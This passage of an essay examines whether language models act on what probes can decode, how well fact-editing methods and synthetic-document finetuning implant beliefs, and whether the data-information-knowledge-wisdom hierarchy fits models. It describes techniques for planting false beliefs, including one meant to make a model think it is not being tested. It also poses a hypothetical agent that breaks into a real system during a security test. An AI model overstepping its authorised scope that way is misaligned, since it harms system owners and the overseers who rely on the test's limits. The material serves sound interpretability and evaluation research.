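The percentage of hazards flagged depends on how readily a model raises the alarm. A model that flagged every patient would catch 100% of them and have no gap at all by this measure, although it would be useless. AUROC also takes the harmless cases into account. For yes-or-no answers it equals the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of harmless cases left alone. Qwen left 84.4% of the harmless cases alone, so its answers score

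(0.451 + 0.844) / 2 ≈ 0.65.

On the same scale, the gap is therefore about 0.33.

A separate problem is that a physician wrote half of the cases. A classifier that detected only whether the physician wrote a case would score about 0.83, since it would flag 132 of the 144 hazards (0.917) and correctly leave 188 of the 256 harmless cases unflagged (0.734).

Basu and colleagues do not address this. They report the model's answers for each half but not the probe's results, and they don't compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. But we can estimate roughly how well the probe did, at a minimum, on the physician's half. There are 144 · 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazardous and a harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 660 of them wrongly. The physician's cases make up 132 · 68 = 8,976 of these pairs. Even if all the mistakes were among those 8,976,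 the probe would have ranked about 92% of them correctly. The model's answers in the same half score only about 0.57, so the origin of the cases can't explain most of the gap.

The wording of the cases might explain more of it. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a case, and a probe on the first layer they tested already had an AUROC of 0.96. At that depth, the average reflects little more than which words appear. A classifier trained on a few hundred labelled cases can apparently recognise most hazards from those words, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model had worked out that the patient was in danger.

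The probe also learned from the labels what the physicians counted as a hazard, whereas the model was given only a short instruction. At least 37 of the hazards concerned privacy or whether patients were taking their prescriptions. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "call 911" and "same day", which a sensible reply about privacy might well omit.

A revised scoring program that also accepted advice addressed to someone other than the patient raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45% to 73%, reclassifying 40 of the 79 hazards originally scored as missed. The looser rules may have given some replies too much credit, but a large part of the original gap evidently came from how the researchers scored the answers.

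### Trying to correct the answers

Whatever its true size, the gap would matter less if researchers could use the decodable information to correct the model. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. One required a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that researchers can adjust. The other three edited Qwen's activations. These are the best results for each, with a second setting and a random control for the concepts:

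| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct alarms lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard-related concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting hazard-related concepts to a high level seen in caught hazards (Steerling-8B) | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 directions from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
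| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard-related concepts was no better than changing random ones, so any corrections probably came from disturbing the model. Intervening through the sparse autoencoder had no effect, but this is weak evidence about better autoencoders because this one was far from sparse, with an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 directions active for each token.

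The last two methods are nearly the same. Both calculate the difference between the average activation for hazards the model caught and for hazards it missed, then push the activations in that direction. At layer 23, a weak push corrected five answers and introduced five errors, much as pushing in a random direction did. A push ten times as strong gave the result in the table, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength.

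Even the count of 19 corrections may be too high. The researchers tested the direction on the same cases they derived it from, and they counted corrections with the original scoring program. About half of the supposed misses disappear under the revised program, so some of the "corrections" may only have changed the wording of advice that was already adequate.

The probe could still be useful even though these edits failed. Basu and colleagues suggest using it as a separate alarm that flags cases for a person to review. This would work even if the model never used the information, as long as the probe remained accurate on patients and writing styles outside its training data.

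### When the surroundings are real

Most of these experiments use small games or single answers, and many of the models are no longer among the best. Current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They could hardly do this if they regularly failed to act on what they had just worked out, so the 21% from the bandit games does not indicate how they usually behave.

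A gap between what a model represents and how it acts could still matter in unusual situations. Suppose developers test how well an agent can break into computers. They tell it that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The agent sees signs that the systems it has reached are real, and breaks into one anyway.

This case wouldn't fit neatly into a gap between belief and action. An agent that discounts the signs may never form the belief that the system is real, in which case its action could be consistent with what it believes. It could also believe that the system is probably real and carry on because finishing the task matters more to it. The same behaviour can have several causes, and different experiments would reveal them:

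| Possible cause of an apparent gap | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works out something that the model doesn't | Train an equally powerful classifier on the text alone | It does as well as the probe |
| The model has the information but can't use it in time | Let the model write down its conclusion before it acts | The action improves |
| The model forms the belief but gives other goals more weight | State the fact plainly in the prompt, then vary what a mistake costs | Stating the fact changes little, but raising the cost does |
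| A habit overrides the belief | Change the labels or the order of the options | The choice follows the label or the position |
| The researchers misjudge the action | Have people who don't know the hypothesis read the full answers | Many of the supposed errors turn out to be reasonable |

For the security test, the most informative experiment would be for researchers to rebuild the situation in a sealed environment and vary what they tell the agent. If the agent stops when the prompt states that the system belongs to a real company, it had probably not drawn that conclusion from the evidence, or had not been sure enough of it. If it continues, better evidence about its surroundings would not have prevented the break-in. A probe could help separate the remaining possibilities, but only if researchers had first shown that it can distinguish a model that believes a system is real from one that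 has only read the words "real system".

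## Does a model act on knowledge that researchers put in?

Nobody knows exactly how a model learned most of its facts, so it is hard to tell why it fails to use a particular one. Researchers can get around this by changing a fact themselves and checking what else changes. If the edited model gives Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower but still directs visitors to Paris, the edit has changed little beyond that one answer.

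### Writing a fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues call their method rank-one editing. It uses the key-value reading of feed-forward layers, except that a key is now the whole list of neuron values at the subject's last token. The layer's second matrix, W, turns this key into a value. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. **Find the key k.** Put short random texts in front of "The Eiffel Tower", run them through the model, and average the neuron values at "Tower".
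2. **Find the value v.** Search for an output vector that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. **Change the matrix** so that k now produces v:

W_new = W + (v − W · k) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀ · k].

The difference v − W · k is what the layer's output for the tower still lacks. The rest of the formula determines how much of that difference the layer adds for any other key q:

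share(q) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀ · q / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀ · k].

The share is 1 for the tower's own key. The matrix C records which entries of the keys tend to be large, alone or together, in ordinary text. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes C⁻¹k as the "unskewed" direction of the new key.

As an invented example, suppose the tower's key is (1, 1) and the Louvre's is (0, 1). Suppose also that, across subjects, the second entry's average square is four times the first's, and that the two entries vary independently. Then C⁻¹k is proportional to (1, 0.25), and the Louvre's share of the tower's change is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Without C, it would be 1/2.

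Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. After an edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 100% of cases for the original wording and in 96.4% for rewordings. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary training on the false statement reached 87.9% on rewordings but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

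As with the edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the change carried over to texts that don't ask for the location. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe a model that listed sights in Rome when asked what was near the tower. In their view, this carryover distinguishes knowing a fact from reciting a sentence.

### What does not follow

All of these prompts contain the words "Eiffel Tower". The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* left the name out and found that the model behaved as if nobody had edited it. The model named the Colosseum when prompted about a famous sight in Rome, and still named the Eiffel Tower when prompted about Paris. After an edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answered "French" when the prompt described her by one of her films.

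This follows from the formula, because the layer adds the new value only to the extent that the incoming key matches the tower's key, and a prompt about Paris contains no such key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. In this respect the edited fact resembles ordinary facts that show the reversal curse. But the training text mentions the tower's real location in both directions, so editing one direction leaves the other unchanged, and the model contradicts itself.

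Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences systematically. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. They ask six kinds of question afterwards:

| Test | Question | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | The answer now includes Prince |
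| Fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | The answer now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Fact that leads to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | The answer now includes Nicholas |
| Other name | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | The answer now includes Nicholas |
| Other correct answers | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson remains correct |
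| Unrelated facts | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits after which the model answered the direct question correctly. Even so, methods that change parameters averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. The models did well when a question used another name for the subject. In GPT-2 XL, rank-one editing scored about 38% on each of the two tests that require combining two facts, and 27% on logical consequences.

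The edit only partly explains these low scores. Models of this size often can't chain two separately learned facts in a single pass, even when neither has been edited. Cohen and colleagues also tested a method that left the parameters unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This scored 29 points higher than rank-one editing in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but the comparison favours the prompt, because the model can attend to a fact there without having to retrieve it from its parameters.

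After a rank-one edit, GPT-2 XL answered only 38% of questions about unrelated facts correctly, although it could answer them before the edit. Cohen and colleagues tested other facts about the edited subject, whereas Meng and colleagues had tested facts about other subjects. The key mostly identifies the subject, not the question, so the layer adds much the same vector whether the prompt is about Prince's siblings or his mother. Accordingly, in most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model gave a wrong answer, unrelated text or something like "unknown" rather than keeping its old answer.

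### Does a fact have a location?

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit partly by causal tracing, which restores activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. The success of their edits seemed to confirm that the middle layers store the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each fact at nine layers, and tested whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found that fact.

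The tracing results did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, their correlation with edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason could be that edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these versions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

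Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing where it is stored. The residual stream is a running sum of what the layers add. Suppose that three middle layers each add 2 to the score of "Paris". An edit that makes any other layer add 10 to the score of "Rome" will change the answer, even if that layer had nothing to do with Paris before. In their words, "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They leave this as a hypothesis because later layers depend on what earlier ones add, so one might not expect layers to be this interchangeable.

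A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer, or any single layer, held the original fact. A model may also use different components to recall facts it learned in later training. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) traces recall of those facts to attention and to the feed-forward layers just before the output, well after the middle layers that Meng and colleagues edited.

### When the old fact comes back

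If an edit only overrides a fact, the original may return when the model approaches the question in a different way, as models that reason before answering often do. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) edited a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The edits could make it produce the right next word, but its reasoning often led it back to the outdated fact. *CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that also process images, argues that such failures went unnoticed because the standard tests don't cover the reasoning.

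*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models edited with rank-one editing or its successors often answer direct questions correctly but fail on questions that require reasoning, especially when they write out their steps. Writing out the steps normally helps a model combine facts, but it also gives the model more chances to retrieve the old fact through a cue that the edit didn't cover. The paper found that training on questions that need the new fact as one step worked much better.

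Developers may also want to remove knowledge from a model, which researchers call unlearning. Training can teach a model to decline a question or answer it differently while leaving most of what it stored intact, and models that have stopped stating a fact often still hold it. Even unaltered models fail to state many facts that they have encoded. Failure to state a fact is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it, and a developer who says that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge needs better support than a list of questions it no longer answers.

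### Training on invented documents

The other way to put in a fact is to imitate how models ordinarily learn facts. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the new fact for granted, and researchers then train the target model on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with two others, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 written by Claude, and the other was AlphaEdit, a newer relative of rank-one editing. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. For the document method, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

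They measured the depth of a belief in three ways, which resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions:

- **Use in distant reasoning.** The model writes code for a smart oven, answers questions about safety in commercial bakeries, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers tell the model that someone has just trained it on something false, ask it to find the error in a text, or have another model argue against the fact over four turns.
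- **Internal similarity to true facts.** A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classifies the new fact. In a stricter test with a smaller model, the researchers train a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant reasoning | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed |
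| Resistance to challenge | Failed | Failed | Passed, except for some of the least plausible facts |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Passed, except for the least plausible facts |
| Probe trained to find implanted falsehoods | Failed | Failed | Passed only for the most plausible facts |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was not built to implant stories several paragraphs long. To use it, Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence edits.

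A model given the false fact in its system prompt used it in its work, and an ordinary truth probe classified the fact as true, yet the model often gave it up when challenged. A truth probe can evidently respond to what the model is temporarily accepting, much as the unsupervised probes of Farquhar and colleagues detected the opinion of a character called Alice.

Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens also did not consistently weaken facts that Qwen3-32B had learned from synthetic documents. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F but still ended with 450 °F. This result is the opposite of what happened after edits to single facts, probably because the documents approach the subject in so many ways. Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents mattered a good deal, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies.

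### Why implausible facts held less well

The inserted claims ranged from events after the model's training data ended, which nothing the model had learned contradicted, to the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the error in a text that stated this law, the model identified the law as the error.

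A likely reason is that a model has learned the true law of gravity along with many facts that depend on it, such as the orbits of planets. The synthetic documents can't rewrite all of them, so the model can still recover the true law when prompted to look for a mistake. Hardly anything else depends on the temperature of a cake. Slocum and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results of the ripple tests. Rank-one edits in GPT-J passed 53.8% of the tests of logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, about which a model has much more to revise.

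The gravity case also makes it awkward to ask whether the model "really" believes the false law. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. If so, training can change a model's tendency to use a law without changing its tendency to defend it, or the reverse.

The strictest probe could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents, which, for example, contain unusually many words that express surprise. Slocum and colleagues reduced this risk by implanting true facts in the same way and requiring the probe to classify them as true.

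### Recalled but not used

A later paper, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), reports that even when a fact was implanted with synthetic documents, models often state it when asked but ignore it in a task where it matters. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For example, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect on a model that is rewriting a web service. Documents about which error checks the rules require in that kind of service worked better.

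That fix makes the result harder to interpret, because if the documents already describe what to do in the task, the model no longer has to infer it from the fact. Slocum and colleagues may have seen less of this problem because their tasks made the fact hard to avoid. For example, a cake recipe has to include a temperature.

The training also has side effects. Højmark and Scheurer saw 2% to 10% of the responses from gpt-oss-120b turn into gibberish, apparently because the model was losing the ability to end a reply.

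Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to give a model false facts without training a new model for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

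Part of that rise may have occurred because the trained model stopped saying where the fact came from, which is enough to raise its score. In a smaller test, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model dealt with a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more common for false facts than for true ones. This is better evidence than the answers alone, though a model that had only stopped checking facts in the tag might produce the same result.

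When a user pushed back, the model held to the new facts less firmly than to facts from separate training. But it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts, an ability that separate training on a single false fact had damaged. Researchers hope to use the method to make a model believe that nobody is testing it, so that they can see how it behaves in real use. In the first experiments on this, telling the model so in the tag did not clearly work better than telling it in an ordinary system prompt.

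## Do the levels data, information, knowledge and wisdom help?

A model may state an implanted fact when asked but fail to use it in a task where it matters. One could say that the model has information but not knowledge, or that it has knowledge but not the wisdom to use it. Information scientists have long arranged these terms in a hierarchy of data, information, knowledge and wisdom (DIKW), and some writers on AI have adopted it. The hierarchy is useful for studying trained models only if its levels correspond to testable differences.

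### Ackoff's five levels

The best-known version comes from the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who presented it in a lecture in 1988 and published it the following year. Martin Frické, an information scientist, illustrates the lowest level with an unmanned weather station in an encyclopedia entry for ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization. Suppose that the station stands beside a greenhouse:

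| Level | Ackoff's meaning | The greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Symbols that record observed properties | The station logs the lowest temperature of every night |
| Information | Data processed into an answer to a question such as "when?" or "how many?" | The grower finds that eleven nights in January fell below −5 °C |
| Knowledge | Know-how that turns information into instructions | The grower sets the heating to come on at the right moment |
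| Understanding | The ability to find and correct errors | The grower notices that the station reads too high because it is next to a warm-air vent |
| Wisdom | Judgement about long-term consequences and what is worth doing | The grower decides whether to heat a greenhouse in winter at all |

The table's entries for understanding and wisdom follow Bernstein's reading in *The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis* (2009). Most later versions of the hierarchy leave out understanding.

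Ackoff held that data and information differ in function, not in structure. The same number is data in the log and information once the grower uses it to answer a question. Information in this sense is relative to a question, as usable information is. Ackoff also wrote that each level includes the ones below it, and estimated that the average human mind consists of 40% data, 30% information, 20% knowledge, 10% understanding and virtually no wisdom. Nothing in the ISKO entry suggests that these figures came from measurement.

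*From Knowledge to Wisdom* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2023) recounts Ackoff's argument that only wisdom is out of reach for machines. Ackoff thought that gains in efficiency and understanding rest on a logic that people can specify and therefore program. But he also thought that the value of an act depends on who performs it, and that ethical and aesthetic values are personal. He inferred that people "will never be able to assign" wisdom-generating systems to automata.

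Eduardo (2026) points out in *From Data to Wisdom* that Ackoff described the hierarchy in prose and that the familiar drawing of a pyramid came later. Its terms have never had settled definitions. In 2007, Jennifer Rowley found that authors usually define each level by the one below it but agree less on how one level turns into the next. In the same year, Chaim Zins published 130 definitions of data, information and knowledge from 45 researchers. A claim that a model "has reached the knowledge level" therefore means little until the person making it chooses a definition of knowledge.

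### Can knowledge be distilled from data?

In *The knowledge pyramid* (2009), Frické argued that the hierarchy is unsound and encourages bad research methods. The main charge is a logical error. If information consists of relevant data and whatever one can infer from them, it can never go beyond the data. But "All rattlesnakes are dangerous" is presumably information, and no number of records about particular rattlesnakes entails it. The mass of an electron is information too, although nobody can observe an electron directly. Even the data depend on theory. A voltmeter shows only the position of a needle, and inferring a voltage from that position requires a theory of the instrument.

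Frické traces the error to two outdated philosophical views. Operationalism ties the meaning of a concept to the procedure for measuring it. Inductivism holds that inquiry starts from neutral observations and generalises from them. To argue against inductivism, the ISKO entry repeats Karl Popper's story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the notes to the Royal Society as evidence. The notes would have been worthless because he had no question in mind.

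Trained models are a good test of these objections, since training starts with data and often ends with something that generalises. The small network that learned addition saw only some of the possible sums but got nearly all the others right. The sums it saw did not entail the general rule, because a network that had only memorised them would have fitted them equally well. The network's design and the penalty on large parameters helped determine whether it learned the rule or memorised the sums. Frické is right that the data alone do not determine the result. This refutes only the view that each level follows logically from the one below, since an inference can be logically invalid and still usually give the right answer.

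The transformer that learned to predict planetary orbits accurately did not learn Newton's law of force. This is also what we would expect from Frické's point about unobservable things, but one failure doesn't show that a model could never learn a concept like force from observations.

Frické complains that the hierarchy encourages organisations to hoard data in the hope that it will one day become information, when it would be better to start with a question and look for data that answer it. Language models are a partial counterexample, because developers collect text long before they know what users will ask, and the resulting models answer a wide range of questions. However, the text is not raw in Popper's sense, because people wrote much of it to explain or answer something. Selection also matters, since junk in the training data greatly reduced how much useful knowledge Allen-Zhu and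 Li's models stored.

Another objection is that data and information consist of statements, which fit into a database, while Ackoff's knowledge is a skill. Someone can ride a bicycle without being able to state how, so refining statements need not produce the skill. Frické would prefer to count knowledge as knowing that something is true, including rules such as that turning down the thermostat makes a room cooler, which managers can at least write down. Frické also argues that wisdom doesn't belong on the same scale, because it needs data, information and know-how but can't be distilled from them.

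Bernstein accepts that the hierarchy may not describe how knowledge develops, but values it for teaching and thinks it should be reappraised but not necessarily abandoned. *Models, Metaphors and Symbols for Information and Knowledge Systems* (2014) blames the pyramid on people who simplified proposals by Ackoff and others, while agreeing that it is a poor basis for designing systems. This defence only partly works, because Ackoff himself included each level in the next and gave the percentages. Murray Jennex replied in 2009 that the pyramid describes what organisations do when they manage knowledge, not how knowledge arises in general. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives no reason to expect the levels to fit a neural network.

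### The levels applied to a language model

The most natural assignment would be this:

| Level | Counterpart | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training text | It is a store of recorded symbols that can't answer a question by itself | It already contains answers, instructions and advice |
| Information | Activations | They process what is relevant to the current prompt | They also represent much that the prompt doesn't ask for |
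| Knowledge | Parametric knowledge | It lasts from one conversation to the next and helps turn a prompt into an output | It includes facts as well as skills |
| Wisdom | Judgement about what to say or do | It shows in actions, and post-training influences it | It has no known place of its own in the model, and people set many of the goals |

Training resembles Ackoff's picture in that a great deal goes in and little remains. After training, though, knowledge comes before information. The words "Eiffel Tower" lead to activations that represent Paris only because the parameters already connect the two. Ilkka Tuomi made a similar claim about people in 1999, arguing that data emerge only after information, and information only after knowledge. A model fits Ackoff's account during training, when text shapes the parameters, and Tuomi's afterwards, when the parameters determine what the model gets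 out of a text.

The level of knowledge has a different problem, because a network stores facts and skills in the same parameters. An old-fashioned expert system kept its facts in one file and the program that used them in another, so one could say which part was information and which was know-how. The distinction is less clear in the network that adds numbers. Its memorised answers looked like knowledge of facts and its method of adding angles looked like know-how, but the same parameters encoded both, and the two coexisted for much of the training.

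Using these levels also means assuming that each item belongs to just one. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. On Ackoff's definition, the link between them is information for the first question but not for the second. If we accept this, a level applies to a fact together with a question, and the model as a whole has no level.

Capabilities also don't have to appear in the order of the hierarchy. AlphaZero produced its own data by playing, so its skill and its data grew together. It chose moves that grandmasters could learn from, although it can't state any facts about chess. For a language model, wisdom may even be easier to imitate than information or knowledge. Advice to put family before money is common in writing, and a model can repeat it in a suitable place long before it can reliably work out whether someone was born in an even-numbered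 month.

### Levels as rungs and as functions

Some surveys of AI nevertheless assign whole generations of systems to these levels. In *Generative AI Act II*, Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025) say that traditional AI worked mainly with data and information, and that the language models of 2020 to 2023 reached knowledge. They describe giving models more computation while they answer, for instance by letting them reason at length, as the step towards wisdom. They suggest that pretraining forms "islands" of loosely connected concepts, that post-training links neighbouring concepts, and that reasoning connects distant ones.

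They present this as a hypothesis, and part of it agrees with controlled experiments in which models often had to write out the steps to combine facts they had learned separately. But calling this wisdom uses the word too loosely. Reasoning also helps a model recall a single fact, and even repetitive filler gave much of the same benefit.

The placement also depends on definitions. Xia and colleagues count "knowing how" as wisdom, while Ackoff counts it as knowledge. By Ackoff's definition, an ordinary program that reads the temperature and controls the heating already operates at the level of knowledge, so traditional AI would always have been one level higher. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) instead arranges scientific knowledge in five levels, from facts through theories, methods and simulations to insight, and discusses how the levels interact.

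Eduardo keeps Ackoff's five terms but treats them as functions that people, institutions and software can all perform. Data are observations, information is their interpretation in context, and knowledge consists of models and their predictions. Understanding is the critical appraisal of those models, and wisdom is judgement about what to do. An inquiry can start with any of the five and return to it.

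One of Eduardo's examples is an AI agent that helps a health insurer review claims. A scanned invoice bills $1,200 for a procedure with an allowed payment of $400. Before anyone suspects fraud, the agent should check whether it read the scan correctly, whether it chose the right billing code, and whether the invoice covers several units. A vision-language model may produce a plausible amount that does not appear on the page. If the next component uses that amount without checking it, the mistake carries through the coding and price comparison and ends up looking like evidence against the doctor.

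In this scheme, the model that reads the scan counts as knowledge, but its output is data for the next component. This avoids the main problem with the levels, because nothing has to stay on one. It also means that each component should treat the previous one's output as an observation that could be wrong. Only people have the authority to deny a claim, and Eduardo uses "wisdom" for the quality of the rules and oversight under which they decide, not for a property of the agent.

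Eduardo also proposes evaluating each function separately. Accuracy on new examples measures a model's predictions, but it doesn't show how reliable they are for unfamiliar cases or particular groups, or whether acting on them does any good. These distinctions help in interpreting the study of 400 patient descriptions. Testing whether a probe separates hazardous from harmless cases evaluates its predictions, while checking whether it does so by recognising which cases a physician wrote evaluates their reliability. An AUROC can't determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each hazard caught, which is a matter of judgement.

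The framework is less useful for explaining why a model failed. Eduardo says it introduces no new methods, and its functions describe what a system does, not its internal states. If the agent approves a false claim, the framework can identify the step where a check was missing. But it has no terms to distinguish a model that never represented the discrepancy from one that represented it and approved the claim anyway.

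Eduardo also recommends separating writing an answer from judging it. Results on hidden knowledge only partly support this. Models were better at judging answers than at writing them, so a model's own check has some value. But a model can also confidently approve a wrong answer, as Gemma 2 9B did with the maker of the Volvo bus, so an independent check is useful as well.

### Could a machine be wise?

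Wiedermann and van Leeuwen disagree with Ackoff about automata. They define wisdom as applying knowledge correctly, through effective behaviour, to create practical and ethical value. In their formal version, an agent is wise in a domain if it meets a specification, based on a theory of the domain and an ethical theory, in every situation. This definition doesn't require the agent to be human, conscious or even intelligent. But they call the wisdom of language models "illusory", because these models know the world only indirectly.

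The definition requires someone to supply E, an ethical theory that covers every situation, but supplying such a theory is much of what people hope wisdom will do for them. The definition also leaves open which theories are acceptable. If any theory is acceptable, a program that empties bank accounts could count as wise under one that approves of theft.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, try to say what wisdom consists of without starting from an ethical theory. On their account, people need wisdom for problems that they can't solve by calculation. The values at stake may have no common scale, for instance, or the situation may be far outside anyone's experience. People deal with such problems partly through rules of thumb and by imagining how events could unfold. These strategies often conflict, so people also need metacognition, which means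 monitoring and controlling their own thinking. It has three tasks:

1. Find out whether the available facts are sufficient, and look for more if they are not.
2. Choose between strategies that give conflicting advice.
3. Check whether the result makes sense before acting on it.

Their examples include Daphne, a leading cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, and Daphne is wise because she recognises which one applies.

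Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make them more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. Their article is an opinion piece, so these benefits are predictions. Some of their evidence for the weakness is also getting old, such as the 2024 studies in which models invented answers or misjudged the strength of their evidence. More recently, Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra came close to acting only when its confidence was above the level it was told to use.

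One proposal is to measure machine wisdom by adapting tests for people. In these tests, a participant reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and raters score the reflection by criteria fixed in advance. A version for AI would need detailed scenarios that are not in the training text. It should also include decisions that AI agents will face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could score the responses if their scores agree with those of human raters.

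Such a test would measure what a model writes about a dilemma, and models don't always do what they write. Johnson and colleagues partly allow for this in one of their training proposals, which is to teach a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then separately to behave accordingly. A benchmark could also test the two separately, by asking an agent to judge a case and later giving it a similar one during its work.

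The behaviour is also hard to score. The tool-use benchmark counted unnecessary lookups as errors, so by its standard Daphne's consultation would be an error if she could have reached the right diagnosis alone. Deciding how much checking is wise requires knowing how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Calibration is easier to measure, but it is only a small part of what Johnson and colleagues mean by metacognition.

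A more basic objection is that good metacognition can serve bad ends. A skilled fraudster knows the limits of their knowledge, considers the victim's point of view, plans for the worst case and abandons a scheme that is going wrong. This would not count as wisdom under several of the psychological theories that Johnson and colleagues review. Robert Sternberg's balance theory requires positive ethical values and a concern for the common good, and in a later attempt at a consensus, moral grounding is one of the two main parts of wisdom.

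Johnson and colleagues reply that nobody has established which values a machine should have. People disagree, and today's values may look wrong to later generations, so fixing them in a machine could hold back moral progress. They would rather give machines good strategies for dealing with conflicting values, such as a bias towards doing nothing when an action would be harmful under one of several norms. They also point out that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that machines might too.

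The first part of this reply is persuasive, but it doesn't remove values from the account. A bias towards inaction requires a list of norms that count, and doing nothing can also be harmful. The second part is weak evidence about machines, because the link in people may depend on things that a machine might not have. Johnson and colleagues themselves mention that shame and guilt help people keep their commitments.

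Ackoff's claim that values are personal suggests a further objection, that only someone with a stake in the outcome can be wise. This isn't true in general, since people want a judge to have no stake in the case, and an adviser who loses nothing by being wrong can still give wise advice. The objection is stronger when the task is to choose the goal itself. Whether the grower should heat the greenhouse depends on what the grower and other people care about, and a system without concerns of its own would have to get the answer from them. This supports leaving the choice of goals to people, but it doesn't show that a machine could never help them choose well.

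### Four tests instead of four levels

An alternative is to ask whether a particular fact is decodable, and whether the model states it, combines it with other facts and acts on it. Some results from earlier experiments show how the two vocabularies compare:

| Result | Description by level | Description by test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first, but Gemma 2 9B almost never writes it | Data, or perhaps information | Decodable, not stated |
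| GPT-4 gives a birth date but can't say directly whether the month is even | Information without knowledge, or knowledge without understanding | Stated, not combined |
| Gemma 2 27B calculates which button is best and presses another | Knowledge without wisdom | Stated, not acted on |

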